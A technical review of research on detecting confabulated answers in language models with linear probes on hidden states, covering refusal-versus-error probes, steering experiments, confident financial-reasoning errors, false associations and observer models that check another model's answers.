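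An informal experiment with Llama 3.1 8B suggests that a model's hidden state can indicate that a question is unanswerable even when the model goes on to answer it. A linear probe on the state at the end of the prompt separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes). Yet the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, and a probe for whether it would correctly decline reached at most 74.1%. On average, the first probe scored the unanswerable questions that the model answered as slightly more unanswerable than those it declined. The 97.4% probably overstates how well the state represents answerability, because the answerable questions came from existing trivia sets while the unanswerable ones, many of them subjective or hypothetical, were written for the experiment, so wording alone may separate them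 well. Even so, a detector that flagged unanswerable questions would not have distinguished those the model declined from those it answered with confabulations.

### How ConfabQA compares refusals with wrong answers

ConfabQA labels what the model did. Its 784 questions cover four domains, each divided into three categories. Qwen3-1.7B replied to them as follows:

| Category | Questions | Correct | Refusal | Wrong |
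|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 143 | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 95 | 147 | 246 |

Kazei added the obscure questions because the labels "before the cutoff" and "correct" would nearly coincide if the set had only well-known and post-cutoff questions. Qwen got two thirds of the obscure questions wrong and refused none of them, but it refused 147 of the post-cutoff questions. Its refusals seem to depend on a recent date in the question rather than on a general signal that the model lacks the answer.

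Qwen3-1.7B graded its own replies in a separate call that included the reference answer. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with it on all 30 replies in a sample, and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 682 of the 784, or 87%. If the two graders had assigned labels independently at their observed rates, they would have agreed on 40.9%. Cohen's κ measures how much of the possible improvement over that chance level they achieved:

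κ = (0.870 − 0.409) / (1 − 0.409) = 0.78.

Some of the disagreements are about whether a reply is a refusal or a confabulation. Gemini graded 38 of the 147 replies that Qwen had graded as refusals as wrong answers. One of those 147 replies was that, as of February 2025, there was no United States Attorney General. That is false and expresses no doubt, so it is a confabulated answer under the definitions used here. Qwen graded a very similar reply, that Ridley Scott had made no sequel to *Gladiator*, as wrong. The most visible difference is that the first reply opens with "As of". If Qwen's grades depend partly on the opening words, a probe that predicts those words will look better at detecting refusals than it is.

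### What the probe adds to the question

Kazei fitted probes to the refusals and wrong answers only, leaving out the correct ones, and compared them with the baselines that use only the question. The figures are accuracies, in percent:

| Model and questions | Most common label | Best text baseline | Best probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, all | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, after the cutoff only | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 |
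| Gemma 2 2B, all | 53.6 | 67.6 | 83.9 | +16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, all | 91.9 | 93.6 | 95.8 | +2.2 |

In the first row, the probe found 122 of the 147 refusals and mistook 33 of the 402 wrong answers for refusals, with an AUROC of 0.944. These figures include 156 wrong answers about matters before the cutoff. Qwen never refused such questions, so any classifier can tell from the date that these answers are not refusals. The second row excludes them, which lowers the text baseline by 4.6 points and the probe by only 2.4, so the hidden states contribute more once the easiest cue is removed.

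The choice of grader matters more. With Gemini's labels, the probe's margin over the word baseline fell from 7.7 points to 3.9. Part of this fall could come from having fewer refusals, since always guessing "wrong" would be right for about 79% of these replies instead of 73%. The rest probably comes from false denials that the original labels counted as refusals. A margin of 3.9 points is still larger than Kazei's label shuffles usually produced for the correctness probes, so a real signal remains, but it is about half as large as with the original labels.

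Llama's margin of 2.2 points is about 12 questions, which is within the variation between test parts. The model refused almost everything it couldn't answer, so there were few wrong answers for a probe to learn from. Kazei therefore also probed Llama's refusals on balanced samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, where the margins were 18.4 and 25.4 points. These tests compared refusals with all attempted answers, right or wrong. Judging by the reported counts, about a third of the attempts on PopQA and probably about two thirds on TriviaQA were correct. The tests are good evidence that a probe can detect an upcoming refusal from Llama's hidden states, but they don't measure how well it can tell refusals from confabulated answers.

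Kazei applied a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to the last layer's output to see what the Qwen probe was detecting. One feature, corresponding to the opening word "As", was active on every refusal but also on 49% of wrong answers. Another, linked to hedging about the present moment, was active on 82% of refusals and 12% of wrong answers. He found no comparable feature for confabulation. The features most typical of wrong answers marked topics such as awards, or formatting that also appears in correct answers. The search was limited because the autoencoder was trained on the base version of the model and captured only about half the variation in the chat model's states.

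Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default and enters a distinct state when it refuses, the reverse of the pattern reported for Gemma and Claude. If so, a detector of this kind identifies only refusals and groups confabulated answers with correct ones.

### What happens when the state is pushed

To test whether the refusal direction influences the reply, Kazei added a multiple of it once to the output of Qwen's last layer, at the end of the prompt, and then let the model write as usual. He did this for 30 questions from each class. The sizes of the additions below are relative to the average length of the hidden state, and negative additions point away from refusal.

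| Original reply | Outcome | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 3% | 10% | 50% | 97% |
| Wrong | Graded a refusal | 10% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 30% |
| Refusal | Graded a refusal | 17% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Graded wrong | 77% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct | Graded correct | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 57% |

A push of 0.9 made nearly every wrong answer begin like a refusal, but only 30% ended as refusals. Before any push, the model said that Luis Llosa directed *Emilia Pérez*, which was directed by Jacques Audiard. After a larger push, its answer began "As of 2024" and then named Miguel Ángel Martínez, which is also wrong. Random directions had much less effect, and pushes of 0.3 along them left at least 29 of the 30 refusals in place.

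Kazei then forced the reply to begin with "As", without editing the hidden states. This turned 37% of the same wrong answers into refusals, and forcing "No" turned 27% into refusals. He takes the similar rates as a sign that the push acts entirely through the first token. With 30 questions, a measured rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 49%, so the similarity alone is weak evidence for his interpretation.

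There is a simpler reason to accept his conclusion. Each layer stores information from its input for later tokens to use, but the last layer's output is used only to pick the next token. Pushing on that output can therefore directly change only the first token. If that token becomes "As", greedy decoding produces exactly the same reply as forcing "As" would. The match follows from where Kazei applied the push, and it would have appeared even if earlier layers encoded a much broader decision to admit ignorance.

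The experiment does establish that the direction controls the opening word, and that the opening word strongly affects what follows. Moving the model away from "As" turned most of its refusals into wrong answers without supplying the missing facts. A matching push along the correctness direction at an earlier layer had no consistent effect. The largest pushes turned 17% of wrong answers into correct ones, whether they went toward correctness or away from it.

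The Gemma experiment is more informative, because Kazei pushed at the 19th layer and the later layers could pass the change on to the rest of the reply. The largest effect, which turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals, needed a push about six times as long as the state. At that size, even a push in the opposite direction turned 40% of wrong answers into refusals and produced garbled openings, so the direction can't explain all of the 87%. Pushes of 0.31 and 0.92 turned 30% and 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. This is moderate evidence that the direction influences whether Gemma refuses. Llama's results are weak evidence either way, because it had only 12 wrong answers about later matters and all of Kazei's pushes on it were longer than the state.

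The direction that best separates refusals from wrong answers is also not the one that changes behaviour most easily. On Qwen, Kazei compared the probe's direction with the feature for "As" and with a direction he had optimised to produce refusal openings. A push of 0.3 along the probe's direction changed the first token to a refusal opening in 35% of held-out wrong answers, compared with 91% for the "As" feature and 100% for the optimised direction. The "As" feature is at an angle of 81 degrees to the probe's direction and classifies slightly less well, with an AUROC of 0.895. A direction can therefore detect refusals well without being the mechanism that produces them.

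Pushing every reply towards refusal would also be a poor remedy. At 0.9, it turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, but it also made 30% of the originally correct answers wrong and left only 57% of them correct.

### Stated confidence and willingness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separated the decision to decline from the writing of the answer. A model first answered a question and, in a separate step, stated its confidence. Only later was it told that it could either show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". For each measure of confidence, he computed

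gap = AUROC for predicting abstention − AUROC for predicting an error.

He tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, without step-by-step reasoning, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. When the models chose from ten confidence labels, the gap was between 0.05 and 0.26. Confidence computed from the probabilities of the answer options predicted errors better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the labels. Its gap was close to zero or negative in seven of eight cases. Across eight models, including four that reason before answering, the average gap for stated confidence was 0.16.

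A positive gap between the AUROC for abstention and the AUROC for errors doesn't by itself show that stated confidence measures anything other than correctness. Suppose a model gives four answers confidences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.5. Confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If the answers at 0.9 and 0.4 are correct and the others wrong, the correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC for errors is 0.75. The gap is 0.25, although the model has used only an imperfect estimate of correctness.

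To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could predict. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This suggests that stated confidence has a separate component tied to the decision to abstain, provided that the option probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about correctness. That assumption is less safe for reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than the option probabilities did in four of seven cases.

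The hidden states of Gemma 4 showed a similar division. Kumaran read them just after the answer, before the prompt that offered the choice to abstain. Linear probes predicted whether the model would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94 and whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. The two probe directions were almost perpendicular. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROCs were only 0.68 and 0.53. Kazei's probes do well at the end of the prompt because a refusal begins with the very next token, whereas Gemma 4's decision was about an answer it had not yet given. The best place to read the hidden states therefore depends on when the model begins to refuse or abstain.

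This design keeps hedge words from affecting the states, since every answer was a choice from a list. Kumaran also showed that the states have some influence on the decision to abstain. He took the direction that separates high from low stated confidence, removed the part it shares with the option probabilities, and added the rest while Gemma 4 was deciding. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often.

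The refusals here replace answers the model had already given, and the 0.94 covers right and wrong answers together. Among the wrong answers, those the model would stand by resemble confabulations, and those it would withdraw resemble admitted doubt. But the decision to abstain is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. In the models without reasoning, abstention was between 2.8 and 22.4 percentage points more common after wrong answers than after correct ones. The AUROC of a yes-or-no signal is (1 + difference)/2, so even a detector that predicted these decisions perfectly would identify wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

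### Hedged answers that still offer content

ConfabQA contains a few hedged answers but does not label them. All 12 of Llama's wrong answers about later matters in the steering test began like refusals, some with phrases such as "I'm not aware of", and then offered an answer. The grader marked them wrong because of their content. A detector would group these replies with the refusals if it predicts refusal openings, or with the confabulated answers if it matches the grader's labels. For such replies, a score on refusals against wrong answers is weak evidence of whether the detector recognises hedging.

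Wording that varies in how much doubt it expresses is the subject of Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. They found that a single linear feature of the hidden states governs verbal uncertainty, meaning how uncertain the wording sounds. It correlates only moderately with semantic uncertainty, which concerns how unsure the model is about the meaning of its answer. The two can therefore come apart in either direction:

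| | Assertive wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Low semantic uncertainty | Doubt neither present nor expressed | Needless hedge |
| High semantic uncertainty | Likely confabulation | Hedge that matches the doubt |

A probe for semantic uncertainty alone can't separate hedged answers from confabulated ones, because semantic uncertainty is high in both. A probe for verbal uncertainty alone can't separate confabulations from confidently worded answers with low semantic uncertainty. Answers that combine high semantic uncertainty with confident wording are the likely confabulations, and Ji and colleagues report that this mismatch predicts hallucinations better than semantic uncertainty does by itself. How much of the improvement reflects knowledge inside the model depends on how hallucinations are labeled. If only confident errors count, the label depends partly on the wording, which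 gives a measure that includes wording a built-in advantage.

They also changed verbal uncertainty while the model was answering, which reduced confident hallucinations on short answers by about 30% on average. This is a relative reduction, so 20 such errors in 100 answers would become about 14. The other six answers may still be wrong, because a wrong answer that expresses doubt no longer counts as a confident error. The hedge can still help users by giving them a reason to check.

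Finding one direction that controls hedging doesn't rule out others, as Kazei's three directions for refusal openings show. Like semantic entropy, the mismatch is also poor at detecting errors that a model repeats in every sample. If such an error is worded firmly, it falls in the same cell as a fact that the model has stored correctly.

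## Telling confabulated answers from correct ones

A model asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony might answer correctly, "Rod Steiger won," or incorrectly, "Paul Newman won." The answers have the same form, neither expresses doubt, and the model may give both names a high probability. A wrong name also lacks the recognisable opening word that most refusals have. A probe can separate wrong names from right ones only if the process that produces the wrong names differs in some regular way, for instance because the model retrieved little information about the subject of the question.

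On ConfabQA, Kazei's probe predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B's answers were correct only 2.4 points better than a classifier that used the question text. Studies of larger models report stronger signals, but they differ in which wrong answers they include and in what they compare the probe with.

### Confident errors on financial questions

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, selected wrong answers that models had given confidently. He gave Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B excerpts from company filings, with about 6,100 questions from the FinQA dataset and 1,138 from TAT-QA. To answer, a model had to find up to three numbers in the excerpt and compute something from them, such as a percentage change. It reasoned step by step and ended with a number, which a program compared with the reference answer.

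Wang then took every question a model had got wrong, and a random sample of those it had got right, and had the model answer each one eight more times with random sampling. An answer counted as confident if all eight new answers agreed with the original. On FinQA, confident wrong answers made up 19% of all answers for Qwen, 14% for Gemma and 5% for Llama. Eight matching answers don't show that a model never varies, since one that gives the same answer 90% of the time will still give it eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%.

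The probe was linear and used the average state over all the tokens the model wrote, including its reasoning. Wang fixed the layer in advance at two thirds of the way through the stack. He compared the probe with three summaries of the token probabilities and with the model's own verdict when asked whether its answer was true or false. He also trained a classifier on all four of these signals. Among the confident FinQA answers, the AUROCs for wrong against right were:

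| Model | Best single confidence signal | Four signals combined | Probe, end of prompt | Probe, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The activations therefore contain information that observable confidence doesn't. Agreement between samples is the same for every answer in the group, so it can't explain the probe's score. The probe also beat the combined signals by 0.11 to 0.16. Over all FinQA answers, confident or not, adding the probe to the combined signals raised AUROC by 0.04 to 0.09. On TAT-QA, adding it raised AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02. The confident group in TAT-QA had 44 to 74 wrong answers per model, too few to establish an advantage for the probe.

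Wang's controls are better than most. He kept all questions about one document on the same side of each split, after finding that random splits raised AUROC by up to 0.03. Removing answers such as "the filing does not provide this figure" changed the probe's lead by only about 0.01. He also trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights. That network has learned nothing, but its states still depend on the text, and the probe reached 0.625. The trained models' probes beat this by 0.08 to 0.14, which is much smaller than their lead over 0.5. The comparison is rough because he tested the random network on a pilot set of all answers, not just confident ones.

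However, he did not fit a text classifier to the questions or the written reasoning. The probe at the end of the prompt already achieves most of the score, and it might be detecting which questions require a difficult calculation. The probe on the whole answer covers the written reasoning, where a wrong operation may be obvious from the text. In Kirin's logic puzzles, a classifier on word counts did as well as the probe when both used the same tokens, and the same could be true here.

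The result also shows little about missing knowledge, such as when a model doesn't remember who won an award, because all the facts were in the excerpt. The wrong answers were still confabulated in the broad sense. In the largest group, which made up 38% to 53% of the confident errors, the model found the right numbers but calculated wrongly. The probe separated these errors from confident correct answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for the combined confidence signals. Its lead was smaller when the model had picked the wrong numbers.

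The probe is useful for choosing answers for human review, but it misses many errors. Of the 5% of Qwen's confident FinQA answers that the probe rated most suspicious, 79% were wrong, compared with 23% of all its confident answers. Reviewing that 5% would catch 17% of the confident errors, and reviewing the top 30% would catch 60%. A probe trained on one dataset lost 0.07 to 0.16 AUROC when tested on the other and usually did worse there than the confidence signals, so each new task would need its own labelled answers.

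### Predicting errors from the question alone

A detector that needs only the question could send a question the model may get wrong to a stronger model before the first model writes anything. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) built one for this purpose in *DRIFT*. (*PARALLAX* uses the name DRIFT for a different detector.) Their detector feeds the hidden states of all the question's tokens at one intermediate layer to a small transformer, which estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. A second version also uses the answer's tokens.

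The tests covered Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, WebQuestions, a set of Google searches and a multiple-choice exam, with GPT-4o grading the answers. Using the question alone, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.81 across the twelve model-dataset pairs, with a range of 0.71 to 0.87. Adding the answer raised the average to 0.85. The question-only version beat semantic entropy in eleven of the twelve pairs.

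These averages are somewhat too high because the researchers used the best layer for each combination. For transfer between datasets they fixed the layer, and most question-only scores on Qwen were still between 0.72 and 0.88. These scores are much better than Wang's results for transfer between two sets of financial questions. Three of the four datasets consist of short factual questions, the kind on which probes had transferred best in earlier work.

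More seriously, no baseline used only the question text. Kazei's comparisons show how much such a baseline can explain, and question difficulty could produce good transfer as well as good scores, since an obscure topic is obscure in every dataset. The grading instructions also count any reply that doesn't match the reference as incorrect, including refusals, so some of the AUROC may come from predicting refusals. The paper also reports that withholding the least certain fifth of Qwen's TriviaQA answers raises accuracy from 85.7% to 91.6%, but this is hard to interpret because its table of labels puts Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA at 56.7%.

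Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector detects uncertainty, so they don't expect it to catch failures of reasoning or mistakes that a model learned from wrong training data. Wang's results are a partial exception for reasoning, as his probe did find some calculation errors.

### Before the answer or during it

An unreviewed study of Llama 3.1 8B, posted on a discussion forum, reports a far larger effect of token position. Its probe averaged the states of the first three answer tokens at the 15th of 32 layers and separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.95. An earlier probe that used only states from the prompt scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The proposed explanation is that the model selects a fact only once it starts to write the name. To make the first three tokens more likely to include the start of the name, the study excluded answers that open with filler such as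 "Well", which left 2,559 answers to questions from four datasets.

It makes sense for a later reading to work better. Under greedy decoding, the state at the end of the prompt determines the answer, but a linear probe may be unable to extract whether that answer is right. Once the model has written the first token of a name, its layers process the name together with the question, and a mismatch between them could show up in the hidden states. Kumaran's correctness probes on Gemma 4 did improve at later positions.

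Position is still unlikely to account for a jump from 0.46 to 0.95. Studies that changed little besides the position found modest gains. Bhatnagar and colleagues gained 0.04 on average from adding the answer. Reading the answer instead of the end of the prompt improved Wang's probe by 0.06 to 0.10 over all answers. Among confident answers, the gain was at most 0.04 on FinQA and between 0.04 and 0.10 on TAT-QA, where there were far fewer errors to measure it on. The forum study also changed the number of layers, from every layer in the failed attempt to a single layer in the successful one. With 4,096 numbers per layer and only a few thousand answers, using every layer makes it easy to fit noise. The 0.46 therefore seems better explained by a flaw in that design than by a lack of signal in the prompt.

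The 0.95 needs care as well. The study shuffled the labels 1,000 times and measured how far apart the two classes ended up. On average the gap was 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 2.27 for the real labels. If both classes follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of d standard deviations gives

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 0.85 corresponds to 0.73, but shuffled labels should give about 0.5 on answers the probe hasn't been fitted to. The gaps were therefore probably measured on the same answers that fixed the direction. Cross-validation did give 0.95, and training on three question sets and testing on the fourth gave at least 0.89, so overfitting can't explain the whole result.

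The high score could come partly from the detector learning which opening tokens tend to belong to wrong answers. An unsure model may default to common names such as "Paul", and the hidden state at that token encodes the word itself. A classifier trained only on the text of the question and the first few answer tokens would test this, but that control is missing.

### Errors that survive rewording

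How easy a wrong answer is to detect might also depend on whether the model could have got it right. Kim and colleagues sorted wrong answers by asking each question again in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five decoding settings. If any of these produced the right answer, they classed the error as recoverable (their term is "semantic illusion"). If none did, they classed the error as persistent if the model never expressed doubt, and as expressed uncertainty if it did at least once. They reserve "confabulation" for persistent errors, but here it covers both recoverable and persistent errors.

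The results depend heavily on the instructions. When every instruction asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were persistent and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding one instruction that invited the model to say it didn't know reduced the persistent share to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty to 32%. So on nearly all the questions that produced persistent errors, the model would admit doubt if given the option.

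Kim and colleagues then ran published detection methods on the original questions. Under the answer-only labels, the methods caught persistent errors 6% less often than recoverable ones. The gap was wider under the second set of labels, where the seven methods based on uncertainty missed 50.4% of persistent errors and 35.9% of recoverable ones. Under the answer-only labels, those seven had missed about a third of each.

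The extra instruction to express uncertainty changed only the labels, not the detectors' inputs, so the results don't show that it makes a model's errors harder to detect. The errors that left the persistent group were those where the model had some accessible doubt, and the uncertainty methods missed only 30.8% of the cases now labelled expressed uncertainty. The remaining 4% are errors that the model asserts even when it is allowed to decline. The miss rate for these errors is uncertain because the standard deviation across the seven methods was 33.5 points.

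These results record only how many wrong answers a method flags, so they don't give an AUROC for confabulated against correct answers. A method that flagged every answer would miss none of the wrong ones. The results still show that methods that use internal states were better at flagging persistent errors than recoverable ones, while methods that look for doubt in the wording did worst on persistent errors.

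### When a false association looks like a memory

A model may assert a wrong answer firmly because it is recalling something real about the subject that doesn't answer the question. For example, "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in text. A model that relies on this link will correctly answer "Chicago" when asked for a city where Obama taught, but will wrongly give the same answer when asked where he was born. If the same process produces both answers, a detector may not be able to tell from the hidden states which one is correct.

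Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this argument on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They turned 12,293 facts from Wikidata into prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and had the models complete them. For each wrong completion they measured how much the answer depended on the name:

1. They recorded the model's probabilities for the next token.
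2. They blocked attention to the name, so that later tokens could not draw on it, and recorded the probabilities again.
3. They computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities.
4. If it exceeded the average for correct answers, they called the error associated. Otherwise they called it unassociated.

Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Separate probes used the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt to tell each kind of error from correct answers. The AUROC for unassociated errors was 0.93 on Llama and 0.92 on Mistral, compared with 0.69 and 0.63 for associated errors.

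The low scores support the argument, but not the stronger claim that the hidden states contain no trace of such errors. Page views of the subject's Wikipedia article, a rough measure of fame, separated Llama's unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, only 0.06 below the probe's 0.93. For associated errors, page views scored 0.48 and the probability of the answer 0.49, while the probe scored 0.69, at least 0.20 higher than both. The probe therefore improved more on these simple signals for the errors that were harder to detect. Part of the 0.93 arises because models are more accurate about famous people. Part of the 0.69 may come from the type of question, since birthplaces may be harder than capitals, and the researchers did not test this by fitting a classifier to the prompts.

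Two design choices may exaggerate the overlap. The rule in step 4 selects errors that depend on the name more than the average correct answer does, which builds in some of the similarity. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but found the same pattern when they disturbed the states directly instead of blocking attention. The probe also used the last layer, where other studies usually found a weaker signal than in the middle layers.

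Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Llama was trained to refuse prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep answering those it got right. On new prompts, it refused 82% of the unassociated errors but only 28% of the associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% of correct answers it refused. Training on associated errors instead raised refusals of them to only 33%.

The mix of errors in a dataset therefore affects any overall score. If a share q of the errors is associated, a single detector's AUROC is

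q × (AUROC on associated errors) + (1 − q) × (AUROC on unassociated errors).

Overall, 16% of Llama's errors were associated, so scores of 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated ones give a weighted average of 0.89. For the best-known subjects, 29% of the errors were associated, which lowers the average to 0.86. Both averages are optimistic, because a probe trained on the two kinds together scored only about 0.8 on unassociated errors. A detector tested mostly on obscure subjects will score higher than it would on the famous people and places that users often ask about.

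Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, show that a model can make confident errors even on questions it can answer correctly. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly in six out of six attempts, then asked them again after a short preamble, either a child asking for help with a school project or a story about two students taking a test. The model now answered some of them wrongly. Between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the certainty cut-off that best separated them from correct answers. The same questions tended to produce confident errors under both preambles. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the overlap between the two sets of confident errors was 27%, compared with about 4% for random sets of the same size.

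The story about the students may exaggerate the effect, because it describes the student who answers as the weaker one, and a model could write a wrong answer to stay in character. The child's request doesn't have this problem because it includes no such character. Simhi and colleagues tested token probabilities and semantic entropy, not probes, so their result shows the limits of output confidence but not whether hidden states would do better.

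High scores on TruthfulQA don't show that a probe can detect a misconception while a model is producing it, because Cho and colleagues' models read prepared answers. In the forum study, the direction for wrong trivia answers was almost perpendicular to a direction fitted to TruthfulQA, with a cosine of −0.12. A probe for failed recall may therefore be of little use for detecting misconceptions.

### The scores side by side

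All the AUROCs below are for wrong against correct answers. The ranges cover the models and, for Bhatnagar and colleagues, the datasets.

| Study | Models | Data | States read | AUROC | Controls passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, confident answers | Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | FinQA | Whole answer | 0.70–0.77 | Output confidence, split by document, random network, refusals removed |
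| Wang, confident answers | Same | FinQA | End of prompt | 0.70–0.73 | Output confidence, split by document |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B | Four question sets | Question | 0.71–0.87 | New datasets (Qwen only) |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Same | Same | Question and answer | 0.76–0.94 | New datasets (Qwen only) |
| Forum study | Llama 3.1 8B | Four question sets | First three answer tokens | 0.95 | New datasets, longer answers regraded |
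| Forum study | Llama 3.1 8B | Not specified | Prompt | 0.46 | None |
| Cheang and colleagues, unassociated errors | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Wikidata facts | End of prompt | 0.92–0.93 | Token probability, fame of subject |
| Cheang and colleagues, associated errors | Same | Same | End of prompt | 0.63–0.69 | Token probability, fame of subject |

None of these studies compared its probe with a classifier trained on the question text. The highest scores also come from sets that include every kind of wrong answer. Scores fall to between 0.63 and 0.77 when researchers limit the wrong answers to those the model repeats or produces by a process resembling recall.

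### Do learned facts form stable regions?

A 2026 account of factual recall gives more reason to think detection can work. In this account, each fact a model has learned corresponds to a stable region of hidden-state space, called an attractor basin. When the model recalls the fact, its hidden state moves into that region and stays there. If the model never learned the fact, no such region exists and the state drifts. The output layer turns either state into a confident next token, so the token probabilities don't show the difference between the hidden states.

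Researchers tested this account by training a language model to associate made-up identifiers with unique codes, so they knew exactly which facts it had learned. The distance from the hidden state to the nearest learned region separated correct recall from answers about unlearned identifiers much better than the spread of the output probabilities did. A detector based on distance could avoid rejecting any correct answers, while one based on output probabilities rejected most of them. The separation also appeared on ordinary factual questions, in a model without the extra training.

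The two accounts agree about many cases:

| Why the answer is wrong | False-association account | Stable-region account |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows nothing about the subject and guesses | Detectable, since the answer owes little to the name | Detectable, since the state is far from every learned region |
| The model knows the subject but not this fact, and gives something associated with it | Hard to detect, since the process resembles recall | Detectable, if the missing fact leaves the state outside every region |
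| The model has learned a false statement | Hard to detect | Hard to detect, since the false statement has its own region |

They disagree about the second case, and the experiment with identifiers probably provides little evidence about it. The model has no associations with an identifier it has never seen, so it has nothing plausible to substitute. But when the question is about a well-known person, the hidden state could settle in the region of some other fact about that person. The distance to the nearest region would then be small, and the answer would be mistaken for a recalled fact.

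The geometry that Cheang and colleagues measured only partly fits the idea of free drift. By the 25th layer of Llama, the states for correct answers had spread far apart from one another, as had those for associated errors, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 within each group. This would make sense if each recalled fact had its own region. The states for unassociated errors stayed closer together, at about 0.5. When the subject was unknown, the states seem to have stayed near a common starting point instead of drifting in all directions.

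In the third case, there is some evidence that errors have their own stable regions. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) reports that questions about misconceptions produce several regions, one for each competing answer, and that the model is highly confident in each. Pushing the states of factual answers towards a region associated with hallucination made hallucination more likely. If errors do have stable regions, a stable state would show that the model has settled on an answer, but not that the answer is true.

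How quickly the hidden state settles across layers might help distinguish confabulated answers from correct ones when the state's position doesn't. In *The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish "confused" errors, in which the states are unstable from layer to layer, from "stubborn" ones, in which they converge too early. Their detector mainly targets confused errors and uses early convergence as an additional signal. If false associations do converge earlier than true memories, a confabulated answer and a correct one could have similar final states but converge at different layers. Cheang and colleagues' associated errors would be a good test of this, provided that the correct answers used for comparison concern equally famous subjects and the same types of fact.

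## Using one model to check another model's answers

Suppose Qwen3-1.7B has answered "Paul Newman won." A second model can read the question and the answer, and a probe on the second model's hidden states can estimate whether the answer is wrong. The model that wrote the answer is the generator, and the model that reads it is the observer. The procedure is:

1. Collect answers from one or more generators and label them.
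2. Run each question and answer through the observer, which writes nothing, and store its hidden states.
3. Fit a probe to those states.
4. For a new answer from any generator, run the text through the same observer and apply the same probe.

The method needs only the generator's text, so it works on commercial models whose hidden states outsiders can't see. It requires one extra pass through the observer.

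When a probe checks another model's answers, it still uses the hidden states of the model it was trained on, and only the text comes from the other model. Papers often call this cross-model transfer or generalisation, but a good score doesn't show that the two models represent errors in the same way. Showing that would require applying the probe to the other model's hidden states, which is a separate problem.

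An observer is a text classifier, like the earlier baselines, but it also uses knowledge from its own training. If it has learned that Rod Steiger won, its hidden states may indicate that "Paul Newman" is wrong, regardless of how the generator produced the name.

### Long answers from five models

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had five models write long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out names, dates, citations and similar details, searched the web for each and labelled it as supported or unsupported. Details it couldn't verify counted as unsupported. The labels are noisy; in texts with 904 planted errors, this procedure caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered details.

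The detector is a linear probe near the end of the stack that scores every token, and a detail gets the highest score of any of its tokens. For the comparison between models, the researchers also trained low-rank adapters, which are small weight matrices added to the layers below the probe. The adapters change the hidden states, so the results show what a model can learn to detect, not only what its original states contain. On three of the models, each trained on 2,000 of its own answers, the adapters made a clear difference to AUROC:

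| Model | Linear probe, own answers | With adapters, own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The other two models were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Obeso and colleagues trained a detector on each model's own answers and tested it on the answers of all five. When a detector was tested on another model's answers, AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model scores. Detectors built on larger models did better on every model's answers, and every detector did better on answers from smaller models.

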